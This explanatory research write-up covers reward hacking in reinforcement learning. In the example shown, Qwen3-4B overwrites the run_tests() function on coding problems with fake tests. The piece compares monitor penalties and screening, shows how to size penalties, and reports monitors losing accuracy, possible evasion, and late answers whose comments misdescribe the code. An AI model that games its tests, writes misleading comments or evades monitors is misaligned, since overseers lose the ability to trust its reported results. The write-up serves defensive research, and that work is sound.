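Some repairs target a particular hack. An open-source coding benchmark can be used to compare them, because the hack is clearly defined and the model discovers it without being prompted to. Qwen3-4B solves LeetCode problems, and each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The model can hack this evaluation by including its own version of run_tests(), which replaces the real one.

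Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a repair, hacking became dominant within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, the models hacked 79% of the time on test problems, and another 14% of the time they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. Some of the replacement test functions did nothing, while others printed the results without checking them or included only tests that the solution would pass.

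The obvious repair is to run the tests where the model's code can't reach them. Monitors are useful for loopholes nobody has found yet. The researchers used a monitor to flag suspected hacks, then either subtracted a penalty from the reward or excluded the flagged answers from the update. They ran each combination three times.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. In both cases, the models became better at coding than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers could not explain. Screening left some hacking because it only ignores hacks and doesn't discourage related habits. The models kept replacing the tests in answers that were correct.

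Imperfect monitors gave mixed results:

- A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only about 80% accurate during training. As a penalty it eliminated hacking, but one of the three screened runs hacked.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was about 50% accurate during training but still caught 85% to 95% of hacks. It gave some protection as a penalty, while two of the three screened runs hacked.
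- An artificial monitor with 90% accuracy, used as a penalty, let one of its three runs hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

The 90% accurate monitor did worse than the less accurate probe, but with three runs each, the difference could easily be luck. Most runs either suppressed hacking entirely or ended with a hacking rate of 40% to 60%, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a repair works.

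False alarms were also harmful. Less accurate monitors generally produced models that were worse at coding, especially when the monitors were used as penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

The failed run with the 90% monitor shows how to set the size of a penalty. A correct answer earned 3.0 plus 0.5 for its format, and an honest wrong answer earned only the 0.5. The penalty was 3.0, so a hack earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it didn't. The average reward for hacking was therefore

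0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is still more than an honest failure earned. In general, hacking pays better than failing honestly unless the penalty exceeds 3.0 divided by the share of hacks that the monitor catches. At 90%, that is about 3.3. A penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but it would also have punished innocent answers more severely after false alarms.

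Screening can fail in a different way. In one run with the judge, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. It eventually screened out nearly everything, so the few hacks it missed dominated what remained of each batch. In another failed run, with the probe, answers from late in the run contained more comments that misdescribed the code. Anyone checking a model's code for hacking should look at what the code does and ignore the comments.

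In the runs where models hacked the reward, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. There were too few such runs to prove that the models had learned to evade the monitors. Still, any detector used as a training reward becomes another proxy, so a team should keep at least one detector out of training.

### What late detection can cost

A team that has closed a loophole could continue training from the latest checkpoint instead of rolling back. The main argument against this is that the model may have learned more than one trick. In the coding benchmark, the function that checked the model's work was always called run_tests() during training, but the test prompts used ten different names. The models still replaced the function most of the time, so they had learned to overwrite whatever function checks their work.

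In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking learned in production reinforcement learning could also lead to misalignment well beyond the original task. Penalising hacks with an accurate monitor reduced this effect. So did *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable and remove that instruction afterwards. The idea is to keep the model from learning to see hacking as disobedience.

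Inoculation prompting was less successful at stopping the hack itself. In the coding benchmark, some inoculated models rarely hacked without the instruction, while others hacked almost every time. The prompt that best prevented hacking also lowered coding performance the most.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues suggest that the spread might happen when a model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts learns to treat satisfying its evaluator as a goal separate from the task. They link this to models that hide their intentions or only pretend to share their developers' aims, and they report that such behaviour can survive later safety training. This mechanism is a hypothesis, and it fits an agent that tampers with its tests much better than a mathematics model that has collapsed to answering 1.

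If the hacking habit can survive later training, closing the loophole at step 800 may not remove it, but a checkpoint from before the hacking began won't have it. Going back from step 800 to step 400 means redoing 400 steps of computation, which is less work than establishing that nothing else has changed across every task the model might be given. Rolling back is possible only if a clean checkpoint still exists, so a team should keep some early checkpoints until the final model has passed its tests. It should also exclude outputs from the hacked steps from later training data.
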